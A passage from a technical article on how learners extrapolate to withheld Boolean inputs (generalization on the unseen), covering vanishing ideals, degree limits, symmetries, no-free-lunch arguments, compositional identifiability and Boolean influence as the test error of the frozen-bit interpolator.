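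*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) applies the same reasoning inside a machine learning system, where a policy chooses between actions and never takes some of them in certain contexts. More data from the same policy does not help identify the effects of those actions in those contexts. That requires either an assumption linking them to the observed actions or a new policy that sometimes takes them. In GOTU, the equivalent of a new policy would be adding withheld strings to the training set.

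### What can take the place of overlap

A problem can be easy even when the training and test inputs don't overlap. In another example from Dong and colleagues, the training inputs lie on a quarter of a circle, and the possible rules divide the plane by a straight line through the centre. If the test inputs lie on the opposite quarter, each has the opposite label to the training point directly across from it, and the best learner makes no errors. If they lie on an adjacent quarter, the best learner is wrong 12.5% of the time on average. Any measure based on density ratios is infinite in both cases because neither has overlap. The error rates differ because of the assumption about the rule. Similarly, a built-in flip symmetry would let a learner recover the majority function from half the cube.

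Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, replace the overlap assumption with one about degree, and they discuss GOTU by name. For real-valued inputs with suitably well-behaved distributions, they show that if the target and the learned function are both low-degree polynomials, small training error implies limited test error. This can hold even if the training and test inputs do not overlap, because a low-degree polynomial that is close to zero on a sizeable region must also be small more generally.

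On the Boolean cube, a low-degree function can vanish on every seen string and still be nonzero on the withheld ones. When x_k is frozen at +1 in training, the function 1 − x_k has degree 1, equals 0 on every seen string, and equals 2 on every withheld one. Kalavasis and colleagues use the same function with the sign of x_k flipped as their counterexample. To recover a version of their result, they require that no single bit have a large influence on the difference between the learned function and the target. If an interpolator is wrong on some withheld strings, this difference still vanishes whenever x_k = +1, so it has the form (1 − x_k)Δ, where Δ does not involve x_k. Exactly half of its squared weight then lies on monomials that contain x_k, so the interpolator does badly on this condition. The condition also depends on errors on withheld strings, so nobody can check it from the training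 data alone.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for a simple kind of linear network, the condition holds early in training, up to a time that grows at least as fast as log n. Stopping before then guarantees that the error on the whole cube is at most a multiple of the error on seen strings. This bound is of little use if the network has not yet learned the rest of the target, because the error on seen strings is then still large.

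*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies a gap between training and test data that resembles training on strings with at most one −1. Only one input at a time is nonzero in the training data, while several are nonzero at test time. One application is predicting the effect of drug combinations from experiments with single drugs. The paper assumes that the outcome is a sum of separate effects and interaction terms, with random noise inside the interaction terms.

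Suppose the outcome is g(a + b + noise), where a and b are the doses of two drugs and g is an unknown increasing curve. Extrapolation is possible because the noise is added before g is applied. With only one drug present, the noise will sometimes push the sum as high as both drugs together would. The spread of outcomes in single-drug experiments therefore contains information about g at values that the doses alone would reach only in combination. Šola and colleagues prove that under further conditions on the curves and the noise, the single-drug data determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination within the tested dose ranges.

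They then trained a model of this form on 11,856 single-drug measurements from a cancer screen and tested it on 358,560 measurements of combinations. Its mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a model that only adds up separate effects and 2.52 for a standard network. On a second, much larger drug dataset, the additive model did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82. The assumption about interactions seems to suit only some data, and single-drug experiments alone would not have shown which. The method also cannot help in GOTU, where the target has no noise, because every seen string has a single fixed label and so there is no spread of outcomes from which to infer anything about the withheld strings.

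## Why the training data leave the target undetermined

Suppose that bit x_k equals +1 in every training string. Pick any function Δ of the n bits, multiply it by 1 − x_k, and add the result to the target:

g(x) = f(x) + (1 − x_k)Δ(x)

Since 1 − x_k is 0 on seen strings and 2 on withheld ones, g fits the training data exactly but can take any value on the withheld strings. Abbe and colleagues write interpolators in this form, which covers every interpolator g because setting Δ(x) = ½(g(x) − f(x)) makes the formula equal g(x) on both halves of the cube.

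If the target is the majority of three bits and x₁ is frozen at +1 during training, each training string has the label +1 unless x₂ and x₃ are both −1. Here are four functions that fit those labels, with their values on the withheld strings.

| Withheld string | Majority | Frozen function | x₁ times the frozen function | ½(1+x₁) times the frozen function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, +1, +1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
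| (−1, +1, −1) | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Δ | 0 | ½(1 − x₂x₃) | −½(x₂ + x₃) | ¼(1 − x₂ − x₃ − x₂x₃) |
| GOTU error | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The function in the last column is the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. By Parseval's identity that sum is the average squared value over the cube, and the labels already fix the seen half, so the minimum is 0 on every withheld string. An answer of 0 is always 1 away from a ±1 label, which makes its GOTU error 1 for every ±1-valued target. Abbe and colleagues worked this out for the four-bit pointer function with x₂ frozen, where the half-square error on the cube is ¼, compared with ½ for the frozen function. (They write the interpolators there as ½(1+x₂) times the frozen function plus ½(1−x₂)r for an arbitrary r, and say that r = 0 gives the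 frozen function. In fact it gives the minimum-norm one.)

The target's coefficients are undetermined in the same way. When x₁ is always +1 in training, the monomials x₂ and x₁x₂ have the same value on every training string, and so do any other two monomials that differ only by the factor x₁. The training data determine the sum of the two coefficients in each pair, but not the individual coefficients. There are 2^(n−1) pairs, as many as there are withheld strings.

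For a general region U, an interpolator can take any value at each withheld string, so the training data leave |U| real numbers undetermined. If the labels must be ±1, there are 2^|U| possible labellings of U. With 15 bits and one of them frozen, |U| is 16,384 and the number of labellings has more than 4,900 digits. Knowing which few bits the target depends on greatly reduces this number. If the target is known to depend only on x₁ and x₂, freezing x₁ leaves four labellings and forbidding (x₁, x₂) = (−1, −1) instead leaves two, so the training data still don't determine the target in either case.

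### Polynomials that vanish on the seen region

The factor 1 − x_k has counterparts for other withheld regions. Two interpolators of the same target agree on every seen string, so their difference is zero there. Every interpolator is therefore the target plus a function that is zero on the seen region, and every such sum is an interpolator. Abbe and colleagues call the set of these added functions the vanishing ideal of the seen region, a term from algebraic geometry. "Ideal" means that the sum of two members is also a member, and so is a member times any function, since zero times anything is zero. A few members, called generators, are enough to build all the others by multiplying and adding.

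When a single bit x_k is frozen at +1, the only generator needed is 1 − x_k. To prove this, take a function v that is zero whenever x_k = +1, and group its monomials by whether they contain x_k, so that v = A + x_kB, where neither A nor B involves x_k. At x_k = +1, v equals A + B, which must be zero for every setting of the other bits. So B = −A, and v = (1 − x_k)A.

When the combination (−1, −1) of the first two bits is missing, the generator is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). A function v that vanishes on the seen region is zero whenever x₁ = +1, so v = (1 − x₁)A by the argument above, where A does not involve x₁. It is also zero when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1, where it equals 2A, so A is zero whenever x₂ = +1. The same argument then gives A = (1 − x₂)B, so v = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)B. For a missing combination of k bits, the generator has one such factor for each bit.

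A generator also gives a rule for rewriting functions without changing their values on seen strings. Expanding (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0 gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, whose right side is the familiar interpolator of x₁x₂. If the training set excludes strings with x₁x₂x₃ = −1, the generator is 1 − x₁x₂x₃ and the rule is x₁x₂ = x₃. For two voters who always vote alike, the rule is x₁ = x₂.

When several bits are frozen, the ideal has several generators, such as 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂. On the cube, the function that is 1 on U and 0 elsewhere would generate the ideal by itself, because multiplying any member of the ideal by it leaves that member unchanged. For two frozen bits, this function is ¼(3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₂), which is less convenient than the separate generators.

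### Averaging over all the possible targets

In the 1990s David Wolpert argued that whether one way of filling in the missing values is better than another on average depends entirely on what one averages over. He measured a learner by its off-training-set error, the expected loss on inputs that are not in the training data. The GOTU error is a case of this where the training data contain every string outside U.

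Once the labels on the seen region are fixed, there are 2^|U| ways to label the withheld set U. At any withheld string, half of these labellings have +1 and half have −1, so a learner that answers +1 or −1 there is wrong under half of them, however it chooses its answer. This is true at every withheld string, so the learner's error rate on U, averaged over all the labellings, is exactly ½, which is a GOTU error of 2.

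*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. For six of the eight kinds, the learner knows whether the oatmeal is tasty. The other two can be labelled in four ways, and any prediction gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. If one of three bits is frozen in training, four strings are withheld, and they can be labelled in 16 ways. Every ±1 predictor makes no mistakes under one of these labellings, one mistake under four, two under six, three under four, and four under one.

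The equality holds only when the network's answers are ±1. If a network outputs a at a withheld string, its squared error averaged over the two labels is ½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1. This is 2 for a = ±1 and 10 for a = −3, and it is smallest at a = 0. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore has the lowest average squared loss, but only because it outputs 0 on withheld strings, which favors neither label.

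Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which picks the model that best predicts held-out examples, would then be no more justified than picking the model that predicts them worst. Critics immediately objected to the argument's premise that all labellings count equally. If every labelling is equally likely, learning is impossible, because the labels of some strings are no evidence about the label of any other. A learner could see the labels of all but one of the 16,384 withheld strings and still have only a fifty-fifty chance of guessing the last. Real targets do not seem to be drawn this way, and the targets in GOTU experiments certainly aren't, because researchers choose short rules such as parity or majority.

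Wolpert replies that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it, and that as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the same unexplained averaging, now over weightings of targets instead of over targets. They think Wolpert is the one who has to justify equal weights, or any probabilities over possible targets. Having no reason to favour one labelling, they argue, is not a reason to treat all labellings as equally probable.

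They defend a weaker statement that needs no weighting. Every algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. On the cube, one such situation is the target that contradicts the learner on every withheld string, since an algorithm that always outputs that target makes no mistakes. GOTU relies only on this weaker result, so the dispute over averages does not affect it.

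Sterkenburg and Grünwald also suggest treating many standard algorithms as having two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, so that an algorithm can be judged relative to its model. Similarly, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes generalization as depending on how closely an algorithm is aligned with the probabilities of the possible targets given the training set. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) make the point for networks in general. Infinitely many data-generating processes fit the same training window to within a fixed tolerance and diverge arbitrarily beyond it. The choice of features, labels and model class governs how a network extrapolates beyond the window but hardly changes its performance inside it. On the cube, one can work out exactly how much of the target each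 assumption determines.

### A limit on the degree

The training data determine the target if they include every string with at most r bits equal to −1 and the target has degree at most r. This follows from a theorem of Abbe and colleagues that any labelling of these strings has exactly one interpolator of degree r or less.

To show that one exists, we can start with any function that has the right labels on the seen strings. Among any r + 1 bits of a seen string, at least one is +1, so the product of (x_i − 1) over those bits is zero. Expanding this product lets us write the monomial of the r + 1 bits in terms of smaller monomials. Every monomial of degree above r contains at least r + 1 bits, so applying this rule repeatedly removes them all.

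Only one polynomial of degree at most r fits the labels on the seen strings. Such a polynomial has one coefficient for each set of at most r positions, and each of these sets corresponds to one seen string, the string whose −1s are in exactly those positions. Finding the coefficients from the labels therefore means solving a linear system with as many equations as unknowns. The system has a solution for every choice of labels, and a square system with that property never has more than one solution.

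The theorem also shows what happens if the assumption is wrong. Majority on three bits has degree 3. With r = 2, only (−1, −1, −1) is missing, and the one interpolator of degree at most 2 gives −5 there instead of −1. The errors get much larger for the product of k bits when k is greater than r. The constant term of the low-degree interpolator is then

1 − C(k,1) + C(k,2) − … ± C(k,r) = ±C(k−1,r),

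while the product has no constant term. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error over the whole cube is at least C(k−1,r)². (The last line of the published proof has r + 1 in place of r.) For the product of 15 bits with r = 10 this is 1001², just over a million, although only about 6% of the cube is missing.

With one bit x_k frozen at 1, a degree limit of 1 or more is not enough to determine the target, because adding 1 − x_k to any target within the limit gives another that fits the same data. Also requiring ±1 values does not always remove the ambiguity, since the constant 1 and the bit x_k both meet that requirement and agree on the training data. But it does in some cases. The only ±1-valued functions of degree at most 1 are the constants, the single bits and their negatives, so if the training labels always equal an unfrozen bit x₂, then x₂ is the only candidate.

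In general, the difference between two interpolators of degree at most d is a member of the vanishing ideal, also of degree at most d. Limiting the degree to d therefore determines the target if and only if every nonzero member of the ideal has degree above d.

| Withheld region | A lowest-degree function that vanishes on the seen region | Highest limit that settles the target |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 1 − x₁ | 0 |
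| x₁x₂ = −1 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ = x₂ = −1 | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₁ − x₂x₃ | 1 |
| More than r bits equal to −1 | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_{r+1}) | r |

A degree limit of 0 allows only constants, so an assumption about degree is useless for the first two regions. The limit depends little on the size of the region. Requiring two voters to agree and forbidding one value of the product of three bits both remove half the cube, but they give different limits.

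Unlike a limit on degree, a preference for low degree always selects one interpolator. Networks tend to approach this interpolator, but it matches the target only if the target has the lower-degree form.

### Symmetries of the target

A function is permutation-invariant if rearranging the bits never changes its value. Its value then depends only on how many bits are −1. Majority and the parity of all the bits are examples.

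When x_k is frozen at +1, this assumption determines the label of every withheld string except one. A withheld string has x_k = −1. If any other bit is +1, swapping it with x_k gives a seen string with the same number of −1s, and therefore the same label. The exception is the string of all −1s, which has no +1 to swap. With 15 bits, the learner can infer 16,383 of the 16,384 missing labels. For three-bit majority with x₁ frozen, it can infer the labels of (−1, +1, +1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1), but has to guess the label of (−1, −1, −1).

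The same assumption does not help when the training set contains only strings with at most r bits equal to −1. Every withheld string then has more −1s than any seen string, and rearranging a string's bits does not change its number of −1s.

Weaker symmetries can be just as useful. The sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits does not change when all the bits shift around a circle. If the strings that start with three −1s are missing, one can shift any string with at least one +1 until the +1 comes first, and it is then a seen string. A learner that knew about the circle would again be missing only one label. (When Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for asymmetry to the training loss, a transformer's error on this task did fall.)

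Majority has a flip symmetry called oddness, which means that f(−x) = −f(x), where −x is the string x with every bit flipped. If the training set contains every string with x_k = +1, knowing that the target is odd is enough to recover it on the withheld strings. When x has x_k = −1, −x has x_k = +1 and is in the training set, so f(x) must be the opposite of the label of −x.

One can also see this in the coefficients. When x₁ = +1, three-bit majority is the same as

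½(1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃).

Each of these four terms may have lost a factor x₁. An odd function contains only monomials with an odd number of bits, because a monomial with an even number does not change sign when every bit flips. So 1 must have been x₁, and x₂x₃ must have been x₁x₂x₃, while x₂ and x₃ were already complete. The result is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which is the majority function.

Assuming the target is odd also determines it on other withheld regions, as long as flipping every bit takes each withheld string into the seen region. This holds if two particular bits are never both −1 in training, or if the product of three particular bits is never −1. It fails for the two voters who always agree in training, because they disagree in every withheld string, and flipping both votes doesn't change that.

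When one bit is frozen in training, the data cannot rule out that the target is odd. Any labelling of the seen half extends to an odd function, by the rule just given, and also to an even one, with f(−x) = f(x). These two extensions have opposite labels on every withheld string, so a learner that wrongly assumed majority to be even would fit the training data perfectly and mislabel every withheld string. Permutation invariance is somewhat easier to check, because different labels on the seen strings (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1) would rule it out. Training data cannot rule out the theorem's degree limit either, because any labelling of the strings with at most r entries equal to −1 can be fitted exactly by a polynomial within that limit.

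### A rule shared between windows

In the earlier four-bit pointer function, the window is (x₂, x₃) when x₁ = +1 and (x₃, x₄) when x₁ = −1. Suppose x₂ is frozen at +1 and the learner is restricted to functions that use this pointer and apply the same unknown rule h to whichever window the pointer selects.

When x₁ = −1, the answer is h(x₃, x₄), and the training set contains all four combinations of x₃ and x₄, so the learner can determine that h is the product of its two bits. Every withheld string has x₂ = −1. If x₁ = +1, the answer must then be h(−1, x₃) = −x₃. If x₁ = −1, the window doesn't contain x₂, so the answer is still x₃x₄.

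The proof requires a full window that excludes the frozen bit. If x₃ is frozen instead, both windows contain it. The first window then gives h(+1, +1) and h(−1, +1), and the second gives h(+1, +1) and h(+1, −1), but h(−1, −1) never occurs. The rule could be either the product of the two bits or the smaller of the two, which would make h(−1, −1) either +1 or −1, respectively. Half of the eight withheld strings depend on this unknown value. Longer inputs mostly avoid this problem because they have more windows.

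A learner that is not given the shared rule might still find it by preferring short descriptions. Abbe and colleagues suggest this for the case where x₂ is frozen. The target takes the parity of the middle two bits if x₁ = +1 and of the last two otherwise. With x₂ frozen, the function is x₃ in the first case and x₃x₄ in the second, so describing it takes two different rules. A bias towards the shortest description might therefore favour the target and lead to a smaller error than a bias towards low degree.

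The argument is plausible, but it depends on the language used for the descriptions. Written as a polynomial, the frozen function is the target with every factor x₂ left out. Both have four terms, but the frozen function has fewer factors, so its description is shorter. The target has the shorter description only if the language can briefly express "apply the same rule to another window". There is a little evidence that transformers are biased toward functions with short descriptions. According to Abbe and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the AND of all the input bits and found that they learned something other than the lowest-degree interpolator. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it was the shortest program in RASP-L, a language for describing the computations that transformers tend to learn. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case, since transformers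 seem to learn the lowest-degree interpolator again once the input contains enough irrelevant bits.

### Additive and compositional structure

Outside the Boolean setting, a growing literature asks when data on some combinations of attributes determine what happens for others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the assumptions, allows only one value for it. The simplest such assumption is that the attributes act additively. If f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁) + b(x₂), then

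f(−1, −1) = f(−1, +1) + f(+1, −1) − f(+1, +1),

and three combinations determine the fourth. This is the degree limit of 1 again. Applied to the product x₁x₂, which is not additive, the formula gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, the same wrong answer as x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use additivity in a less restrictive way. Their running example is photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and the training set has every combination except waterbirds on land. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability density, given its attributes, is a sum of one term for each attribute plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The image does not have to be a sum of a bird and a background.

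They prove that if a model of this form matches the true distribution on the seen combinations, it also matches it on every combination in their "discrete affine hull". Each combination can be written as a row of 0s and 1s, with one position for each possible value of each attribute. A new combination is in the hull if its row is a weighted sum of seen rows, with weights that add up to 1. For example, the row for waterbirds on land equals the row for landbirds on land, minus the row for landbirds on water, plus the row for waterbirds on water. The model's additive terms combine in the same way, so if they are correct up to a constant for the seen combinations, they are also correct up to a constant for the new one. The constant then drops out because probabilities must add up to 1.

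The assumption guarantees nothing outside the hull. Strings that flip a frozen bit are outside it, because if every training string has x_k = +1, so does any weighted sum of them whose weights add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every attribute value to occur in training, but this requirement is not always enough. With two attributes, seen combinations can be grouped by linking any two that share a value. Additivity then extends each group only to the combinations of the values it contains. The two voters who always agree produce only (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which share no value, so additivity leaves the split votes undetermined.

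When the seen combinations are chosen at random, relatively few are needed for the hull to contain every combination. With m attributes of d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws are enough with probability at least 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with ten values each and a probability of at least 95%, this is about 3,300 draws from 100,000 possible combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) has a related result for two concepts with n values each. If a network represents an image internally as a sum of one vector per concept, two combinations per concept value can be enough to train a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With ten values per concept, that is 20 seen combinations and 80 unseen.

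*Position* (2025), a paper on self-supervised learning, notes that existing proofs of generalization to unseen combinations in computer vision rely on structural constraints such as additivity, and that most representation learning methods do not generalize to such combinations in practice. Some newer results replace additivity with assumptions about how an output is built up in steps. In *Learning by Analogy* (2025), the data come from hidden variables, each of which depends on a few others. A new combination is predictable if it gives every hidden variable inputs within the range that variable received under some training combination, which can differ between variables. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly defines compositional generalization as a match on the training data that extends to a strictly larger set, and gives conditions under which one can recover the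 hidden structure that makes this possible.

A frozen bit would violate the condition in *Learning by Analogy*, because any step that uses the bit directly never receives the value −1 in training. The shared window rule avoids this problem through the stronger assumption that two steps apply the same function in different places, so what is learned about the rule from one window also holds for the other.

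*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a general criterion for when two models that agree on the observed conditions also agree on an unseen one. They do so exactly when certain identities between them extend to that condition. The paper also cites Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who predict the effects of untried combinations of interventions by assuming, among other things, that only a few Fourier coefficients are nonzero. That assumption alone would not determine the target when a bit is frozen, because the data fix only the sum of the two coefficients in each pair, and assigning the whole sum to either monomial uses one term. If the frozen function has four terms, there are 16 equally sparse candidates, including the pointer function and its frozen version.

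It can be hard to tell whether such assumptions hold. For their method of predicting drug combinations, Šola and colleagues must also assume that the interaction part of the outcome moves in only one direction as the noise increases. Their network does not enforce all the assumptions in their proof. The user must also choose how many interaction terms to include. Šola and colleagues usually use one and find that the choice rarely matters much, but they say this is not easy to show from single-drug data alone. They recommend checking it by measuring the error on a test set.

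## Boolean influence as the test error for one frozen coordinate

When x_k is frozen, one way to divide each undetermined sum of two coefficients is to put all of it on the monomial without x_k, which gives a function that ignores x_k. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues showed that this function's half-square error on the cube is the Boolean influence of x_k on the target.

### Two definitions of influence

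The Boolean influence of bit k is the sum of the squared coefficients of all monomials that contain it:

Inf_k(f) = Σ f̂(S)², over all sets S that contain k.

For a ±1-valued function f, the influence of bit k is also the probability that flipping bit k of a random string changes the output. *Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) calls bit k pivotal on a string where this happens. If f is a voting rule, a voter's influence is the probability that their vote decides the outcome when everyone votes at random.

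We can show that the two definitions agree by grouping the monomials of f by whether they contain x_k. This gives f = A + x_kB, where neither A nor B involves x_k. Flipping x_k switches the output between A + B and A − B, a difference of 2B. If the outputs are ±1, this difference is 0 or ±2, so B² is 1 where the bit is pivotal and 0 elsewhere. The average of B² is therefore the probability that the bit is pivotal. By Parseval's identity, it is also the sum of the squared coefficients of B, and the coefficients of B are those of the monomials of f that contain x_k.

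A parity is a single monomial with coefficient 1, so each bit in it has influence 1. A bit that the target ignores appears in no monomial with a nonzero coefficient, so its influence is 0. In the majority of three bits, x₁ appears in the terms ½x₁ and −½x₁x₂x₃, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Counting strings gives the same answer, because x₁ is pivotal when x₂ and x₃ differ, which they do in half of all strings.

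With n voters, n odd, one vote is pivotal when the others split evenly, which has probability

C(n−1, (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1).

For 15 voters this is 3,432/16,384, or about 0.21. It falls slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The two definitions of influence can differ when outputs are not ±1. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare extend influence to real-valued functions by defining it as the mean square of the discrete derivative B, which is half the change in output. For example, a majority vote between two voters, with ties counted as 0, is ½(x₁ + x₂). Flipping x₁ always changes the result, but by 1 instead of 2, so the influence of x₁ is ¼. This matters for pointer functions because Abbe and colleagues score ties as 0 when a window of even length takes a majority vote.

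They also worked out the influence of any bit outside the pointer, for windows of length w that wrap around at the end of the string. Each such bit belongs to w windows and has a different position in each. A pointer of p bits selects each window with probability 1/2^p, so the bit's influence is the total influence of the window's rule (the sum of the influences of its w inputs) divided by 2^p. With three pointer bits and three-bit windows, the bit's influence is 3/8 for parity, 3/16 for majority and 3/32 for the minimum.

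With longer windows, each bit belongs to more of them, but for some rules it matters less within each one. For parity, a bit matters equally in windows of any length, so its influence grows in proportion to w. The minimum changes with a given bit only if all the other bits in the window are +1, so each bit has influence 1/2^(w−1) within a window, and from w = 3 onwards a longer window reduces the total.

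### The frozen function and the min-degree interpolator

The frozen function is the target with +1 in place of x_k, or A + B in the notation above. It gives every withheld string the label of its seen neighbour, the string that differs only in x_k. Its coefficient on a monomial S without x_k is

c_S = f̂(S) + f̂(S∪k),

where S∪k is the same monomial with the factor x_k added. This is the whole of the sum that the training data determine.

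The min-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest degree profile, which lists a function's squared weight on monomials of each degree, from highest to lowest. Abbe and colleagues compare profiles in dictionary order, so the first entry where two profiles differ decides which is smaller. The majority of three bits has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0). With x₁ frozen, its frozen function ½(1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃) has the profile (0, ¼, ½, ¼), which is smaller because its first entry is 0 rather than ¼.

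A low maximum degree is not enough to make a function the min-degree interpolator. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always +1 in training. The functions x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ both fit the data and have degree 2. But the first has a squared weight of 2 on degree-2 terms and the second has only 1, so only the second can be the min-degree interpolator.

At most one interpolator has the minimum profile. If two different interpolators had it, their average would also be an interpolator. At the highest degree where their coefficients differ, the average would have less squared weight than either, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside it. The average would then have a smaller profile than the supposed minimum.

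For one frozen bit, the min-degree interpolator is the frozen function. The only monomial of degree n is the product of all the bits, which contains x_k. The smallest profile gives it a coefficient of zero, so the coefficient of its partner of degree n − 1, the product of the other bits, must equal their whole sum. Since that coefficient is now fixed, the weight on degree n − 1 is smallest if every monomial of that degree containing x_k also has a coefficient of zero. The coefficients of their partners of degree n − 2 then equal the corresponding sums, and the same argument continues down to the constant, leaving no weight on any monomial containing x_k.

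### Why the error equals the influence

Subtracting the frozen function from the target gives

(A + x_kB) − (A + B) = (x_k − 1)B.

The square of this difference is 0 on seen strings and 4B² on withheld ones. Since B does not depend on x_k, B² has the same mean on both halves of the cube, so the squared difference averages to twice that mean over the whole cube. Half of this average is the mean of B², which is Inf_k(f).

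Abbe and colleagues prove this as Lemma 1, using coefficients. Moving f̂(S∪k) from its own monomial to the partner makes both coefficients wrong by the same amount. This doubles the squared error, and the factor ½ in the error cancels the doubling. The corresponding GOTU error is four times the influence. Freezing the bit at −1 instead gives the same result, because the frozen function is then A − B and the difference is (x_k + 1)B, which has the same mean square.

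For a ±1-valued target, the lemma is almost obvious, because copying the neighbour's label fails exactly when flipping x_k changes the label. The version with coefficients also covers real-valued targets and extends to learners that use the frozen bit.

Take the four-bit pointer function and group its terms by x₂:

f = (½x₃x₄ − ½x₁x₃x₄) + x₂(½x₃ + ½x₁x₃).

Here B = ½(1 + x₁)x₃, which is ±1 when the pointer x₁ is +1 and 0 when it is −1. Its mean square is ½, so x₂ has influence ½. The frozen function is

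½(1 + x₁)x₃ + ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄,

and its error is ½. The bits x₁ and x₄ also have influence ½. The bit x₃ belongs to both windows and has influence 1, so if training froze x₃ instead, the frozen function would be wrong on every withheld string.

With x₂ frozen, the minimum-norm interpolator has an error of only ¼, although the influence of x₂ is still ½. It splits each of the four sums, all ±½, equally between the two partners, so each of its eight coefficients is off by ¼.

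The influence depends only on the target and the frozen bit, and it equals the error of a learner that ignores that bit. Other interpolators can have a larger or smaller error. Using the influence to predict a network's error therefore also requires a reason to think that training produces the frozen function. Abbe and colleagues later proved that, in suitable limits, training approaches the min-degree interpolator for random features models, deep diagonal linear networks and two-layer linear networks.

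### Abstaining and guessing

For ±1-valued targets, answering 0 on every withheld string gives an error of ¼, and guessing +1 or −1 by a coin flip gives an expected error of ½. Ignoring the frozen bit therefore beats answering 0 only if that bit's influence is below ¼, and beats guessing only if it is below ½.

| Target | Frozen bit | Error when ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Product of some bits | One of the factors | 1 |
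| Four-bit pointer function | x₂ | 0.5 |
| Majority of 3 | Any | 0.5 |
| 3 pointer bits, windows of 3, parity | Any outside the pointer | 0.375 |
| Majority of 9 | Any | 0.273 |
| Majority of 11 | Any | 0.246 |
| 3 pointer bits, windows of 3, majority | Any outside the pointer | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 10 | Any | 0.002 |
| Any | One the target ignores | 0 |

(The pointer functions with three pointer bits have windows that wrap around.)

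Ignoring a factor of a parity gives the largest error a ±1 answer can have, while ignoring one bit in the minimum of ten gives almost none. For a majority vote, ignoring one voter beats answering 0 only when there are at least 11 voters. This comparison depends on the squared loss, under which 0 does well because it is a hedge between +1 and −1. But 0 is never the correct label, and anyone who needed a label would have to round it to one of the two. If we count wrong labels instead, ignoring a coordinate still beats random guessing when its influence is below ½.

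The average error over all n choices of the frozen bit is the total influence divided by n. O'Donnell shows that the total influence is the sum of |S| f̂(S)², since each squared coefficient counts once for every bit in its monomial. For a ±1-valued target, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so this sum is the average degree of the monomials, weighted by their squared coefficients. In the four-bit pointer function, half the weight is on monomials of degree 2 and half on monomials of degree 3, so the total influence is 2.5 and the average error is 0.625. A learner that ignores the frozen bit therefore has a high average error on targets with most of their weight on large monomials.

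Many voting rules are monotone, meaning that changing a vote from −1 to +1 never changes the result from +1 to −1. O'Donnell proves that for an odd number of voters, no monotone rule has a larger total influence than majority. So with 11 bits, the frozen function's error on any monotone target, averaged over which bit is frozen, is at most 0.246, just below the ¼ for answering 0. Freezing a single important bit can still give a much larger error. In a dictatorship, where the result is always one voter's choice, that voter has influence 1 and everyone else has influence 0.

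The Poincaré inequality also gives a lower limit on the total influence, namely the variance of the target. This variance is 1 if the target takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. The average error of the frozen function on such a target is then at least 1/n, so some bit has an influence of at least 1/n. For a dictatorship, the average error is exactly 1/n.

### When some of the weight leaks

Networks often put part of a learned coefficient on the monomial with the frozen bit. Let β_S be that part, as a share of c_S, so that the learner gives β_S c_S to S∪k and (1 − β_S)c_S to S. Its mistake on S∪k is f̂(S∪k) − β_S c_S. On S, the mistake has the same size and the opposite sign, because the two coefficients have the correct sum. Adding up the squared mistakes and halving gives

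error = Σ (f̂(S∪k) − β_S c_S)², over all sets S without k.

Abbe and colleagues derive the formula for linear targets, where the constant and x_k are the only pair with anything to divide. With no leakage, every β_S is zero and the formula reduces to the influence. If β_S = f̂(S∪k)/c_S for every pair, the learner has recovered the target and the error is zero.

Leakage lowers the error from a pair if β_S c_S has the same sign as f̂(S∪k) and is less than twice its size. In the pointer example with x₂ frozen, the error is

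¼[(1 − β₃)² + (1 − β₁₃)² + β₃₄² + β₁₃₄²],

where the subscripts list the bits of S. The target has x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃, so leakage in the first two pairs restores something that belongs there. The other two terms of the target, x₃x₄ and x₁x₃x₄, do not contain x₂, and any leakage from them is a mistake. Shares of one half in the first two pairs alone bring the error down from 0.5 to 0.125. Shares of one half in the last two alone raise it to 0.625.

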